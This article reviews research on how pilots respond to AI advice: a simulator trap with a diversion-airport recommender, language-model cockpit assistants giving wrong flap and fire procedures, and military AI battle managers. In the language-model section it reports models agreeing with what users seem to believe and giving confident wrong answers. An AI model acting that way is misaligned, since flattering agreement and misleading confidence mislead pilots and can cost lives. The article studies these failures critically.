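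When Hamburg closed, three pilots in the recommendations group ignored the tool's proposals, and two of them thought of the traffic. The five who considered the proposals all chose Hanover. But the pilots decided for themselves whether to consider the proposals, and someone who habitually ignores suggestions may also be more likely to think about other aircraft, whatever the tablet shows.

Preparing ahead helped less when the emergency wasn't the one pilots had prepared for. The engine failure kept them busy for several minutes, and by then the aircraft had moved and their earlier understanding of the situation was out of date. Before Hamburg closed, most had been planning for an urgent landing along the route, but they turned out to need a convenient airport near the destination. The researchers couldn't tell from the comments whether pilots with both kinds of help reasoned any differently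 at that point from those with recommendations alone.

### Influence without a recommendation

Half of the pilots who had only hints also chose Hanover, although the software never proposed it. This was probably because the software used red to mark the slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports, where braking was rated "medium to good". Pilots without AI help saw the same words in plain text and either called them not critical or passed over them. Many pilots who saw the red marking found it hard to ignore, even though they also thought that the runway was fine. One of them explained why she had looked at Hanover: "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

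Even a hint reflects a judgement about how much a fact matters, because someone has to decide when to mark it in red. If the software marks one airport in red and leaves another unmarked, a pilot in a hurry can read the table as a ranking. Some pilots who were given hints did look for airports without highlights.

This also makes it harder to say what influenced the pilots' choices in the recommendations group. Their version differed from the plain table in its proposals, the order of the airports and its highlights. The hints group is a closer comparison because it also saw highlights, and the gap in Hanover choices between these two groups was only six against four.

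### Do the numbers hold up?

Zhang and colleagues compared the groups with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples because it counts the possible outcomes directly. Seven of the 16 pilots in the recommendations and no-help groups chose Hanover. If the tool made no difference, those seven could be any seven of the 16, and there are 11,440 ways to pick seven.

In 224 of these 11,440 ways (28 × 8), six of the seven come from the recommendations group, and in another 8, all seven do. That makes 232 ways to get a result at least this lopsided, or about 2% of the total. So if the recommendations had no effect, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would occur about once in 50 such experiments.

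This result is less convincing than it looks. The test was one-sided, so it counted only an increase in Hanover choices as evidence of an effect. That is defensible because the researchers had predicted an increase, but a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.04. They also compared each of the three AI versions with no help, and each comparison was another chance of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, giving 0.017, which the result narrowly misses. The other two comparisons were not significant even without a correction (p = 0.14 for hints and 0.28 for both).

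The paper also gives the *relative risk*, which is one group's rate divided by the other's. It is 6/8 divided by 1/8, or 6, so pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39.18, which includes 1 (no effect), so the result doesn't rule out that the tool made no difference. The interval is so wide mainly because only one pilot in the no-help group chose Hanover, and a ratio based on a single person is very uncertain.

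The result also depends on individual pilots, because one different choice could have made it non-significant. The one-sided p-value would have been 0.059 if five pilots with recommendations had chosen Hanover instead of six, and 0.066 if two pilots without help had chosen it instead of one.

The evidence for a shift away from Berlin is stronger. Seven pilots without help chose it and none with recommendations did. If the tool made no difference, the two-sided probability of a result at least this extreme would be about 0.0014. Zhang and colleagues did not report this test, and it is easy to find an extreme result by picking the most striking row of a table afterwards. But even after correcting for ten such comparisons, the figure would be about 0.014. This is good evidence that the recommendations version, taken as a whole, changed which airport pilots chose.

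The experiment provides much weaker evidence on whether hints during normal flight protect pilots from a bad recommendation later. Three pilots with both kinds of help chose Hanover, compared with six who had recommendations alone. A gap at least that large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in six. If the true rates matched those observed, researchers would need about 30 pilots in each group to have a good chance of confirming the difference.

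### Would it happen in a real cockpit?

The software used no machine learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because a formula with so many criteria is as hard for a pilot to understand as a neural network. That seems right about the pilot's reaction, which depends on what the screen shows, but it is less clear for the software's mistakes. Someone can read a list of criteria and notice that traffic is missing, whereas a learned model has no such list to inspect and might ignore traffic, or misjudge it only in rare conditions. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compares two kinds of learned model for choosing an emergency airport, so tools of this kind may soon use machine learning instead of hand-tuned formulas.

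Thirty of the 32 pilots were first officers. Captains carry the final responsibility and may be more used to overruling advice, or more confident that they don't need to check it. Differences in experience between the groups probably don't explain the result, since the median in each group was between 2,450 and 2,750 flight hours.

The airline's preferences also make the result harder to interpret. Pilots who asked what their company preferred learned that it would like Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. For pilots who received recommendations, this answer agreed with the AI's advice to choose Hanover and may have made that advice more persuasive. The company's answer can't by itself explain the difference between the groups, because pilots without AI help could ask the same question and nearly all of them chose Berlin, which was also on the company's list.

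Each pilot also decided alone, whereas an airline crew has a second person who might mention the traffic. A crew that headed for Hanover would soon hear from a controller that the airport was full. They would probably have to change plans again with less fuel left, which is unpleasant but far from an accident. A trap about a short or closed runway could have worse consequences, though pilots might check those things more carefully.

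Finally, the experiment had only one trap. Traffic may be unusually easy to forget, or Hanover may be unusually easy to accept because it is Hamburg's normal alternate. Several traps of different kinds would show whether recommendations suppress independent thinking in general, but they would also make pilots suspicious, which is presumably one reason researchers use so few.

### Speed and the case for recommendations

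Pilots don't always choose well without help. In 2000 the crew of a Hapag-Lloyd airliner flying from Crete to Hanover could not fully retract the landing gear, which increased fuel consumption. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, but the aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway. A tool that recommended Zagreb might have led the captain to land there instead.

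*Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, cites simulator research in which a diversion decision took up to 20 minutes. At a cruising speed of 450 knots, an aircraft covers 150 nautical miles in that time, so the best airport may be behind it when the crew decides.

Zhang and colleagues timed each decision from when the pilot opened the tool, or switched it to emergency mode, to when the pilot announced an airport. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds faster on average than those without AI help, those with hints 99 seconds faster, and those with both 119 seconds faster. The 85-second difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), while the other two were statistically significant.

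In the sick-passenger scenario, pilots with both kinds of help were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. This difference was also marginal (p = 0.073), although it met the paper's significance threshold of 0.1. Pilots without AI help were about as fast as those with only one kind, since they could check the nearest airport themselves. In the scenario where Hamburg closed, pilots were not in a hurry and the versions did not differ.

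Pilots were never faster with recommendations alone than with hints, which surprised the researchers. They attribute this to unprepared pilots having to verify the proposal before accepting it, which used up the time the proposal saved. One pilot predicted this, saying that with both the computer's view and one's own to consider, "you'll probably need ages to figure it all out".

The comparison makes the hints look slightly more helpful than they were, because pilots who had them could study the airports before timing began. Studying airports during quiet cruise is still worthwhile, as long as the emergency resembles what the pilot prepared for.

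### What the pilots thought about bias

In interviews afterwards, 17 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or saw no use for them. Critics worried about losing their part in the decision. One snapped his fingers to show how quickly this could happen: "ah okay, if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Others saw no threat because they considered questioning the system part of a pilot's job.

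One captain compared the influence of AI recommendations to a problem crews already have. If he says which airport he prefers before asking his first officer, the first officer will probably agree, and the crew loses a second opinion. So he lets the other pilot speak first. On this view, pilots are influenced because they hear an answer before working one out, rather than because they have special faith in computers. A tool that opens with a ranked list puts every pilot in the first officer's position.

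All the pilots accepted the hints and highlights. One said they gave the feeling that "I'm using the system, not that the system is using me". Yet four of the eight pilots in that group chose Hanover, and the red marks seem to have been part of the reason. Pilots may notice and resist pressure from an explicit proposal but see a colour in a table as information. Their comfort with a design is therefore a poor measure of how much it influences them.

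Four pilots pointed out that AI could also reduce human bias, for example by showing good airports that a crew doesn't know well. This could have happened in the medical emergency. Pilots who had flown in the region said that colleagues are often reluctant to divert to Africa, and that this reluctance was unwarranted in this situation. But nearly everyone chose Casablanca anyway, so the tool had no bias to correct.

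Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was seeing all the information in one place, which had little to do with AI advice because even the plain version provided it. The most common question, asked in some form by 17 pilots, was which factors the tool took into account. This was a sensible question because the trap was a missing factor, but asking it did not protect those who started from the tool's proposal.

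### Other studies with pilots

No later experiment seems to have given licensed pilots a wrong recommendation from this kind of system and compared them with pilots who received no recommendation. The closest contrary evidence comes from an older study, Dao et al. (2015), in which 35 airline pilots acted as ground operators and helped a lone pilot choose a diversion airport, using software that recommended one. In questionnaires, the pilots said that the software was not very transparent and that they did not always trust its first recommendation, which suggests some healthy resistance. But people can misjudge how they behave, as the airline pilots in the 1990s did when they insisted that they would not shut down an engine because of one message.

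Most of the recent work comes from DLR and reports opinions about tools more than effects on decisions. Djartov and Würfel (2025) report that pilots found DLR's advisory system helpful. González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *DLR Project NICo*, tested a different airport ranking with seven two-pilot crews in a full-motion A320 simulator. The flaps jammed shortly after take-off, which increased fuel consumption and the runway length needed, and bad weather affected several airports.

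Their software ranked airports on distance, fuel on arrival, crosswind and the runway left over after stopping. It used a method called TOPSIS, which imagines an ideal airport with the best value on every criterion and a worst one with the poorest. Each real airport's score is

score = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from ideal),

where "distance" means difference in quality, not miles. An airport 0.6 from the worst and 0.2 from the ideal scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. All four criteria counted equally unless the pilots changed the weights.

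The crews liked the ranking, and the 12 pilots who completed the workload questionnaire rated their workload at an average of only 7.41 out of 100. González Cabeza and colleagues take this as a sign that the application lowers workload, but no crew flew without it, so an easy scenario would explain the score equally well. The ranking was never deliberately wrong, and the paper does not report how many crews chose the top-ranked airport. The ranking's four criteria do not include traffic, so this tool might well have put Hanover first too in the Hamburg closure.

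Pilots can spot such gaps when they have time to look. In the online study by Paul and colleagues, which used a similar ranking, 13 of 14 pilots said the filter for airports used by their airline did not cover what airlines need. They asked for criteria such as maintenance, medical care and a spare runway in case one closed. But they were reviewing a prototype in a video call and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

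Ternus found no significant difference in most measures of trust between pilots who saw more explanation and those who saw less. The exception came in the second session, when pilots who saw more explanation were more satisfied that they had enough information to trust the system appropriately. Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that pilots want context as well as accuracy before they will rely on a recommendation. Neither finding shows whether better explanations would lead pilots to reject bad advice more often.

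DLR's newest airport assistant, which Niermann and colleagues describe, would handle the Hanover trap better. It evaluates 16 categories of information, and the current capacity of the airport and its airspace is among the three that count most in normal flight. If the capacity data were up to date, the software could rate Hanover lower. Pilots can also compare an airport of their choice with the top two.

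The assistant always ranks its three best airports, even if they are only a point apart. Niermann and colleagues explain that rating several airports as equally good "would again require pilots to conduct their own comprehensive analysis", which the system is meant to avoid. The pilots who rejected Hanover because of traffic had done that kind of analysis. A longer list of criteria makes the assistant less likely to miss a factor, but could also make pilots less likely to look for a missing one.

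The assistant's recommendations may also reflect some of the pilots' biases. The developers note that people favour airports ahead of them even when the best one lies behind, and found that crews accept an airport ahead more readily. The software gives priority to airports ahead, mainly because the aircraft keeps moving while the crew decides. That is a good reason, but pilots are less likely to question a recommendation that matches their habits.

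Research outside aviation gives some reason to expect a smaller effect than the one in the Hanover experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their own work, and when other studies of that type did find bias, the evidence was much weaker. Many of the clearer cases involved paid online workers judging things they had no stake in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

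Airline pilots choosing a diversion airport are experts doing their own work, so on this evidence they should be fairly resistant to an AI's advice. Six of eight still chose Hanover, perhaps because nothing they saw exposed the trap. A doctor looking at a scan can see that the software has marked the wrong spot, but the pilots had to remember something that wasn't on the screen, and experience helps with that only if the situation brings it to mind. Chance is the other possible reason. With groups this small, only a large difference can reach significance, so the true effect may well be smaller than the one the experiment found.

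## What is different when the assistant is a language model?

Unlike the tool that recommended Hanover, a language model can answer questions on almost any subject, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. In a 2025 simulator study, two pilots who used a language model crashed after it gave them wrong advice about flaps. The advice matched what most pilots already believed. Two pilots are very little evidence, but much newer models have made similar mistakes in tests without pilots.

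### From a question to an answer

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text from everything that came before. It learned to do this from a very large amount of writing, so it can produce a plausible sentence about an aircraft whose handbook barely appeared in that writing. A false statement presented as fact by the model is called a *hallucination*.

To make this less likely, most assistants for pilots use *retrieval*, which means searching a set of documents before answering. The developers cut the aircraft's handbook and other documents into short passages. A separate network converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When the pilot asks a question, the software converts the question into an embedding too and picks the passages with the most similar embeddings. It gives the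 question and these passages to the language model, which writes an answer.

*AviationLLM* (2025) describes these steps in a system for teaching aviation theory. The system's developers can replace an outdated regulation without retraining the model. Stanford's Learjet assistant also uses retrieval, which Stanford University (2026) compares to a very advanced "Ctrl + F".

A common way to compare two embeddings is to multiply them number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares). For an invented example with two numbers instead of hundreds, suppose the embedding of the question is (3, 4), that of the take-off page in the pilot's own handbook is (4, 3), and that of the same page for another aircraft is (5, 12). The pilot's page scores 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the other page scores 63 / (5 × 13) = 0.97,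 so the software would fetch the wrong one. Developers can avoid this by limiting the search to documents for the pilot's aircraft. But the software could still confuse very similar pages in the same handbook, such as the procedures for an engine fire on the ground and in the air.

Errors can enter at every step:

- Speech recognition can mishear a number or lose the word "not".
- The search can fetch a passage for the wrong aircraft, weight or phase of flight.
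- The documents may not contain the answer. *Unlocking the Potential of Past Research* (2025), a paper on healthcare software, warns that the model may then still generate an incorrect one.
- The model can leave out a condition in the passage, or replace an unusual instruction with the usual one.
- If the software adds live flight data, as the *LeRAAT* prototype does, a faulty sensor can distort the answer.

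Errors in speech recognition, search and writing add up. If each step is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 91% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97).

Simpler software avoids some of these problems. AVweb's *MiraCheck Brings A Virtual Copilot To Smartphones* describes an app that reads out a stored checklist when the pilot says, for example, "go to Engine Failure". The app could open the wrong checklist, but it can't make up a step. However, it can't help a pilot who doesn't know which checklist to ask for.

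### The Telluride experiment

The study with the flap advice comes from MIT and Dynamic Object Language Labs, a Massachusetts company. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) had 23 volunteer pilots fly a desktop simulator alone. Each played a commercial pilot flying a fully loaded Beechcraft G36, a single-engine propeller aircraft, out of the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado. The researchers set the temperature to 39°C, which made the air as thin as it normally is at about 14,000 feet. The pilots had unlimited time to plan and could use the aircraft's handbook, the web and an ordinary chatbot.

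The researchers randomly gave each pilot one of two assistants without telling them which. One was Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model that could retrieve information from aircraft manuals, instructional flying videos, and runway and airspace documents. Pilots could type or speak their questions, and the researchers encouraged them to use the assistant but did not require it.

The other assistant, LISA, issued short spoken and written alerts without being asked. It read the same flight data as the pilot, such as position, airspeed and engine speed, and used rules and machine learning to compare them with official reports of past accidents and near-accidents. In one flight, LISA warned about the chosen runway, reminded the pilot to set the propeller and flaps, gave a climb speed, then warned about airspeed.

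Both scenarios recreated conditions from real accidents. In the engine scenario, the engine was already losing power, and the only sign was that it was turning at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the usual 2,650 to 2,700. The pilot had to notice this and abandon the take-off. All eleven pilots with the language model took off, lost control and hit the ground. Of the pilots with LISA, 80% abandoned the take-off.

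The researchers then told the pilots what had gone wrong and reset the simulator with a healthy engine. In this climb scenario, the aircraft stood at the end of a runway that faced into the wind. Taking off into the wind is normally better, but this runway sloped uphill and led into a closed canyon. The 419-page handbook also called for raised flaps, whereas most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly lowered. Pilots had two attempts to climb to 14,500 feet to clear the mountains. Four of the eleven pilots with the language model succeeded (36%), compared with all of those with LISA.

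Nine of the eleven had stopped using the language model by then. The other two asked it for help, and it gave them an answer about flaps that holds for most training aircraft but not for the G36. Arnold and colleagues report that this answer "put to rest" one pilot's doubts. Lowering the flaps reduced the aircraft's performance and contributed to both crashes.

### Did the language model cause the crashes?

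The study had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether the language model was worse than having no assistant. The closest comparison is in the climb scenario, which nine pilots in the language-model group flew without using the model. Five of those nine crashed, as did both pilots who used it. If using the model made no difference, there would be about a 38% chance that both users were among the seven who crashed. The stronger evidence against the model is that its advice was wrong and made the aircraft climb worse.

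The engine scenario revealed a different weakness. A pilot who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to ask about it, so an assistant that only answers questions would probably fail here even if every answer were correct. The comparison doesn't show that language models are worse than other software at detecting engine trouble, because the two assistants also differed in when they spoke and how much they said.

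LISA's advantage in the engine scenario was almost certainly not due to chance. The paper doesn't give the size of the LISA group, but ten pilots would fit its 80% success rate, since the researchers excluded anyone who declined to fly. If eight of ten pilots succeeded with LISA and none of eleven did with the language model, chance alone would produce a gap that large in LISA's favour about once in 4,500 experiments.

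But the test suited LISA very well. The team that built LISA also chose the scenarios, which mirrored the kinds of accidents described in LISA's reports. The researchers state that both assistants had the same documents, but their list of the language model's documents doesn't include accident reports. The study also had no flights on which LISA's warnings were wrong or unnecessary, so it provides no evidence about its false alarms.

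### Emergency tasks for newer models

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models newer than Claude 3 Opus on 73 emergencies in two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper Seminole. The emergencies included engine failures, fires and electrical faults. Each model acted as the pilot monitoring, reading instruments and setting switches by sending commands to a simulated cockpit while an imaginary captain flew.

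Some conditions in the cockpit change only when the model has taken the right actions. An electrical fire in the Cessna, for example, keeps burning until the standby battery and the other required switches are off. Each task has a list of final goals, some of them critical, and rules that the model must not break at any point. Setting a switch correctly later doesn't cancel an earlier violation.

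If a critical goal is unmet, the score for goals is zero, and otherwise it is the share of goals met. A model that meets both critical goals and three of four others gets 5/6, or 0.83. It still fails the task, because success requires every goal and no safety violation. Each model tried each task three times, with these results:

| Model | Successful attempts | Attempts without a safety violation | Tasks completed all three times |
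|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 90.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.2% | 85.8% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 81.3% | 11.0% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 77.2% | 2.7% |
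| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.7% | 84.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

Two-thirds of the failed attempts met every critical goal but missed something else. Some of these misses would be minor in a real aircraft, so the success rates probably make the models look more dangerous than they are. Safety violations are more worrying, and GPT-5.6 Sol committed one in about 1 in 37 attempts.

The models had no access to the emergency procedures and had to recall them. An assistant that retrieves the right procedure should do better. The study also did not compare the models with human pilots, and no pilot received advice from them, so the results cover what the models know and do, not how they influence pilots.

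The models also did much better at answering questions than at handling emergencies. Six of them answered between 74% and 89% of 1,200 multiple-choice aviation questions correctly, while their success rates on the emergencies ranged from 12% to 59%. Qwen3.5-397B scored about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the questions but completed less than half as many emergency attempts. A good score on such tests therefore doesn't show that a model can guide a crew through an emergency such as a fire. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), a separate test of operational knowledge, found that even the strongest models were not reliable enough for operational use.

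### Skipped steps and the wrong general rule

Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed attempts by four of the models and found that the most common problem, in 54% of them, was inconsistency. Without giving a reason, a model would skip a step it had carried out in another attempt at the same kind of emergency, or set a control correctly and later change it to a wrong setting. Even the best model skipped steps this way. A pilot who gets a complete checklist from an assistant at home may therefore get one with a missing step in the air.

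The other main problem, in 39% of the failures, was that the model justified an action that conflicts with the handbook. During an engine fire in the Seminole, for example, the pilot should open the cowl flap, which lets air flow through the engine compartment. Three of the four models closed it in some attempts, and one explained that this would starve the fire of oxygen, a sensible-sounding reason that someone without the handbook could easily accept.

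During an electrical fire in the Cessna, all four models sometimes opened the cabin vents to clear smoke while the fire warning was still on, although the handbook says to wait until the fire is out. In one attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the standby battery armed, so the fire kept burning. It read the warning five more times and wrote that it "might just stay lit until we reset things". It then opened the vents and restored electrical power.

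Better models made far fewer unexplained errors but about as many explained ones. The weakest of the four models had 526 unmet goals and safety violations without a visible reason, and the strongest had 114. The number with a visible reason was between 117 and 164 for all four. Better models may therefore be harder for a pilot to check, because a larger share of their mistakes come with an explanation.

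The same pattern appears across all 12 models. From the four types of emergency, Yuan and colleagues selected the 20 tasks on which at least three models had given the same mistaken reason. A model whose overall success rate was 10 percentage points higher than another's typically did only about 4 points better on these 20 tasks, compared with 12 points better on the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of attempts on the 20 tasks and in 80% on a matched set that the weaker models had found about equally hard.

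The flap advice at Telluride was the same kind of error, because the model gave a rule that holds for most aircraft instead of the instruction for this one. Retrieval did not prevent it, although the aircraft's manual was among the documents. The paper doesn't report whether the search missed the passage or the model failed to use it.

Errors like this are especially risky for a pilot, who may have learned the same general rule from the same sort of aircraft. If the pilot and the assistant both rely on that rule, neither can catch the other's mistake. Asking another language model might not help much, since several models gave the same wrong reasons.

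### Choosing the risky option

An assistant can get the facts right and still recommend more risk than a pilot would accept. In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues gave six hypothetical choices to 36 professional pilots, 36 people who had never flown, and one language model. The table shows how often each chose the risky option.

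| Choice | Pilots | Non-pilots | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the weather radar | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Continue despite the risk of a serious failure | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| Fly on through a storm that could damage the aircraft | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Risk 20 rescued people to save 30 more | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Gamble to reduce certain deaths | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Gamble to save more people than a certain number | 43% | 47% | 0% |

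In the rescue question, the gamble has a 50% chance of losing everyone. It saves 0.5 × 50 = 25 people on average, against 20 for returning at once, so an assistant that only maximised the average would choose it. All the pilots preferred to bring home the people already in their care. The last two questions come from research on how wording affects choices, which finds that people tend to gamble when options are worded as losses and play safe when they are worded as gains. The model followed that pattern. De Morais and colleagues conclude that imitating human answers to abstract puzzles doesn't give a model the safety habits of pilots.

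This is weak evidence about language models in general. The model was Phi-3-Mini, a very small model with about 3 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained further on aviation texts. Larger models may well choose differently. Each 100% in Phi-3-Mini's column is effectively one model's answer to one question. The paper reports a highly significant difference between the pilots and the model (p < .005), but comparing 36 pilots with a single model can't give a p-value below 1/37, or about 0.027. The pilots also never saw the model's choices, so the study doesn't show whether those choices would have influenced them.

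### Fluent, long, confident and agreeable answers

Very little of the research on how people react to language models involves pilots. The main measured result is that nine of the eleven pilots at Telluride stopped using their language model. Many complained about its long answers, but they had also just crashed, so length may not have been the main reason they stopped.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight pilots worked through a checklist in virtual reality while a small language model chose whether to present each piece of guidance as text, sound or a visual cue. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the experiment tested how guidance was presented, not how pilots respond when a model makes something up.

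Other concerns come from studies of people who are not pilots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reviews research suggesting that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible, and that people are especially likely to skip checks when their minds are busy. The second effect could be strong in a pilot handling an emergency, although pilots have checklists and training in cross-checking that most chatbot users lack.

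*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 192 users often verified answers that mattered to them but typically accepted answers to minor questions. A pilot who does the same would check a fire procedure but accept a flap setting, because flaps seem routine. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 77 people worked with a model into which researchers had planted false information. Some hesitated over the false information but still accepted it. The same paper cites a study in which a warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the effect of specific false statements on their reasoning. If pilots react the same way, an on-screen notice that the assistant can make mistakes won't do much to protect them from a specific error.

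An assistant could state how sure it is. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the assistant marks 8 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones as uncertain. That leaves 87 unmarked answers, only 2 of them wrong. This helps if the pilot keeps checking the unmarked answers, but many pilots would probably stop after months of good ones. The remaining errors may also be like the flap setting, where the wrong answer is the one most pilots expect. Nobody seems to have tested such markings with pilots in flight.

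Language models also tend to agree with what the user seems to think, so a pilot who asks "flaps ten for take-off, right?" may be more likely to hear yes than one who asks for the setting. This tendency, the general rule about training aircraft, or both could have caused the wrong answer at Telluride. Either way, agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If a pilot is 70% sure of a setting, and an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time agrees, the pilot should be about 95% sure. If the adviser would have agreed whether or not the setting was right, the pilot should still be 70% sure.

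### What private pilots can buy

Private pilots can already pay for language-model assistants such as PilotGPT, which costs $49.99 a month or $479.99 a year. It answers questions about weather, regulations, airports and the pilot's own handbook, once uploaded. It is advertised as able to pull up checklists in the cockpit and work without an internet connection. A model that runs on a phone or tablet has to be far smaller than the ones at the top of AeroCopilotBench, so it may depend more on finding the right passage.

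The company promises "No hallucinations and no guessing" in PilotGPT's App Store listing, but *Safety first*, a page on its website, states that language models hallucinate and can mix passages from different aircraft's handbooks. There, the company promises only that the assistant will quote its source and admit when it isn't confident. This account is more credible, though the company publishes no error rates to support it.

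According to the same page, users mark bad answers with a thumbs-down, staff review them, and the company retrains the model every day. This could fix mistakes that pilots notice, such as a wrong speed for their own aircraft, but not mistakes that they believe. If a pilot already thinks the flaps should be down and the assistant wrongly agrees, the pilot has no reason to mark the answer as bad.

iPad Pilot News' *Can AI Brief Your Next Flight?* tried three products on a planned trip from Ohio to Oshkosh in Wisconsin. PilotGPT identified thunderstorms as the main risk, suggested follow-up questions and recommended against flying later in the day. WxBrief Copilot, at $9.99 a month for 15 briefings, compared the forecast with the pilot's own minimum conditions and left the decision open. PreFlightIQ rated individual risks as green, yellow, red or unknown. The reviewer found the tools useful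 for summarising and for spotting risks, but warned that they can be wrong with surprising confidence. One reader reported that PilotGPT had suggested an odd altitude for a simple flight. These are single trials on the ground, where a pilot has time to read the official forecast as well.

Glide AI takes typed or spoken questions on more than 100 official US and Canadian documents, according to its App Store listing. In July 2026 Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026), whose flight-planning app many private pilots use, previewed a connector that lets ChatGPT read a pilot's flight plans and answer questions about them. In the same announcement, the company's chief executive, Brad Surak, promoted its own AI engine, which he says cross-checks its output, by calling general AI "confident, but often wrong". But the connector sends the pilot's questions to a general model of the kind he criticised.

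Developers also want to transcribe controllers' instructions. Daleo (2026), in *AI Transcriptions Are Coming to ForeFlight Mobile*, reports that Jeppesen ForeFlight and the aircraft maker Archer Aviation have begun adding this to the ForeFlight app and plan to share more in 2027. PilotGPT already offers transcription, but its developers expect it to remain a test version for two to three years because the radio is noisy and controllers speak fast. They tell pilots to keep listening and reading instructions back. A pilot who misheard an altitude could catch the mistake in the transcript, unless the transcript was wrong too.

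## How does combat change the risk?

Combat makes bad advice harder to recognise, and it raises the danger of both following bad advice and ignoring good advice. No published experiment seems to have measured how often fighter pilots accept a wrong target identification from an AI. The most useful evidence comes from 2003, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their software had mistaken for enemy missiles.

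### What an enemy changes

An airline crew choosing a diversion airport usually has several minutes. When two fighters fly towards each other at 600 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by 20 nautical miles a minute, or one mile every three seconds. A pilot who spends 15 seconds checking an identification ends up five miles closer to an aircraft that may be about to fire.

The enemy also tries to deceive the sensors, for instance by jamming a radar or releasing decoys. Data about an opponent are hard to get in real combat and not always accurate, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-linked military think tank. In DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight contest, an AI beat a human fighter pilot in every simulated dogfight, but it received exact data about the other aircraft and never had to interpret sensor data.

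Deception also makes test results less informative. In an extreme hypothetical case, a system could correctly identify 98% of the aircraft in its tests and still always be wrong against an enemy who always uses the one kind of jamming behind its mistakes. If software keeps learning after deployment, an enemy can also distort the data it learns from, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. In a letter to the Pentagon, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the possibility that adversaries would manipulate hastily introduced systems to cause an incident, since the United States could lose bases or overflight rights abroad as a result.

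Combat pilots also get fewer chances to find out whether the advice was right. A crew that diverts to another airport soon learns if it was a poor choice. A fighter pilot may fire at a symbol on a screen from dozens of miles away and never see the target. Most fighter pilots seldom or never fire at a real enemy, and in exercises their own side plays the opponent.

Careful monitoring by the military could make up for some of this, but the Pentagon's record is uneven. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Officials from three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

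Finally, a wrong shot usually can't be undone. A crew that shuts down a healthy engine can often restart it, but a pilot can rarely call back a missile fired at an airliner or a wingman.

### Starsage: an AI battle manager

Fighter pilots normally get help from human air battle managers, who watch radar and other sensors and tell pilots where enemy aircraft are and where to fly. In August 2025, US Air Force and Navy pilots tried an AI version called Starsage, made by the American company Raft, while flying F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s in a military exercise.

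Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon's groundbreaking test* describes two exchanges. When the pilots checked in, Starsage compared their reports with the day's orders and reported that enough aircraft were airborne to start the mission. Later, when pilots asked about threats, it reported a single group of five enemy aircraft. Despite the headline, Starsage gave information rather than directions in both exchanges, and the pilots still had to decide where to fly and whether to shoot. A human battle manager monitored every scenario, and pilots could have Starsage call that person.

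Starsage worked from a simulated sensor feed, so the test could show whether pilots and software can communicate usefully, but not whether the software can interpret a jammed or incomplete radar picture.

Shubhi Mishra, Raft's chief executive, claims that Starsage cuts some decisions from minutes to seconds and improves accuracy. She also points out that each pilot can have their own AI battle manager, whereas a human one serves several pilots. That is an advantage if the human is overloaded. Her claim that such technology would have prevented the 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington is more doubtful. The helicopter crew missed a key instruction because another radio transmission blocked it, and the same could happen to an AI that speaks over the radio.

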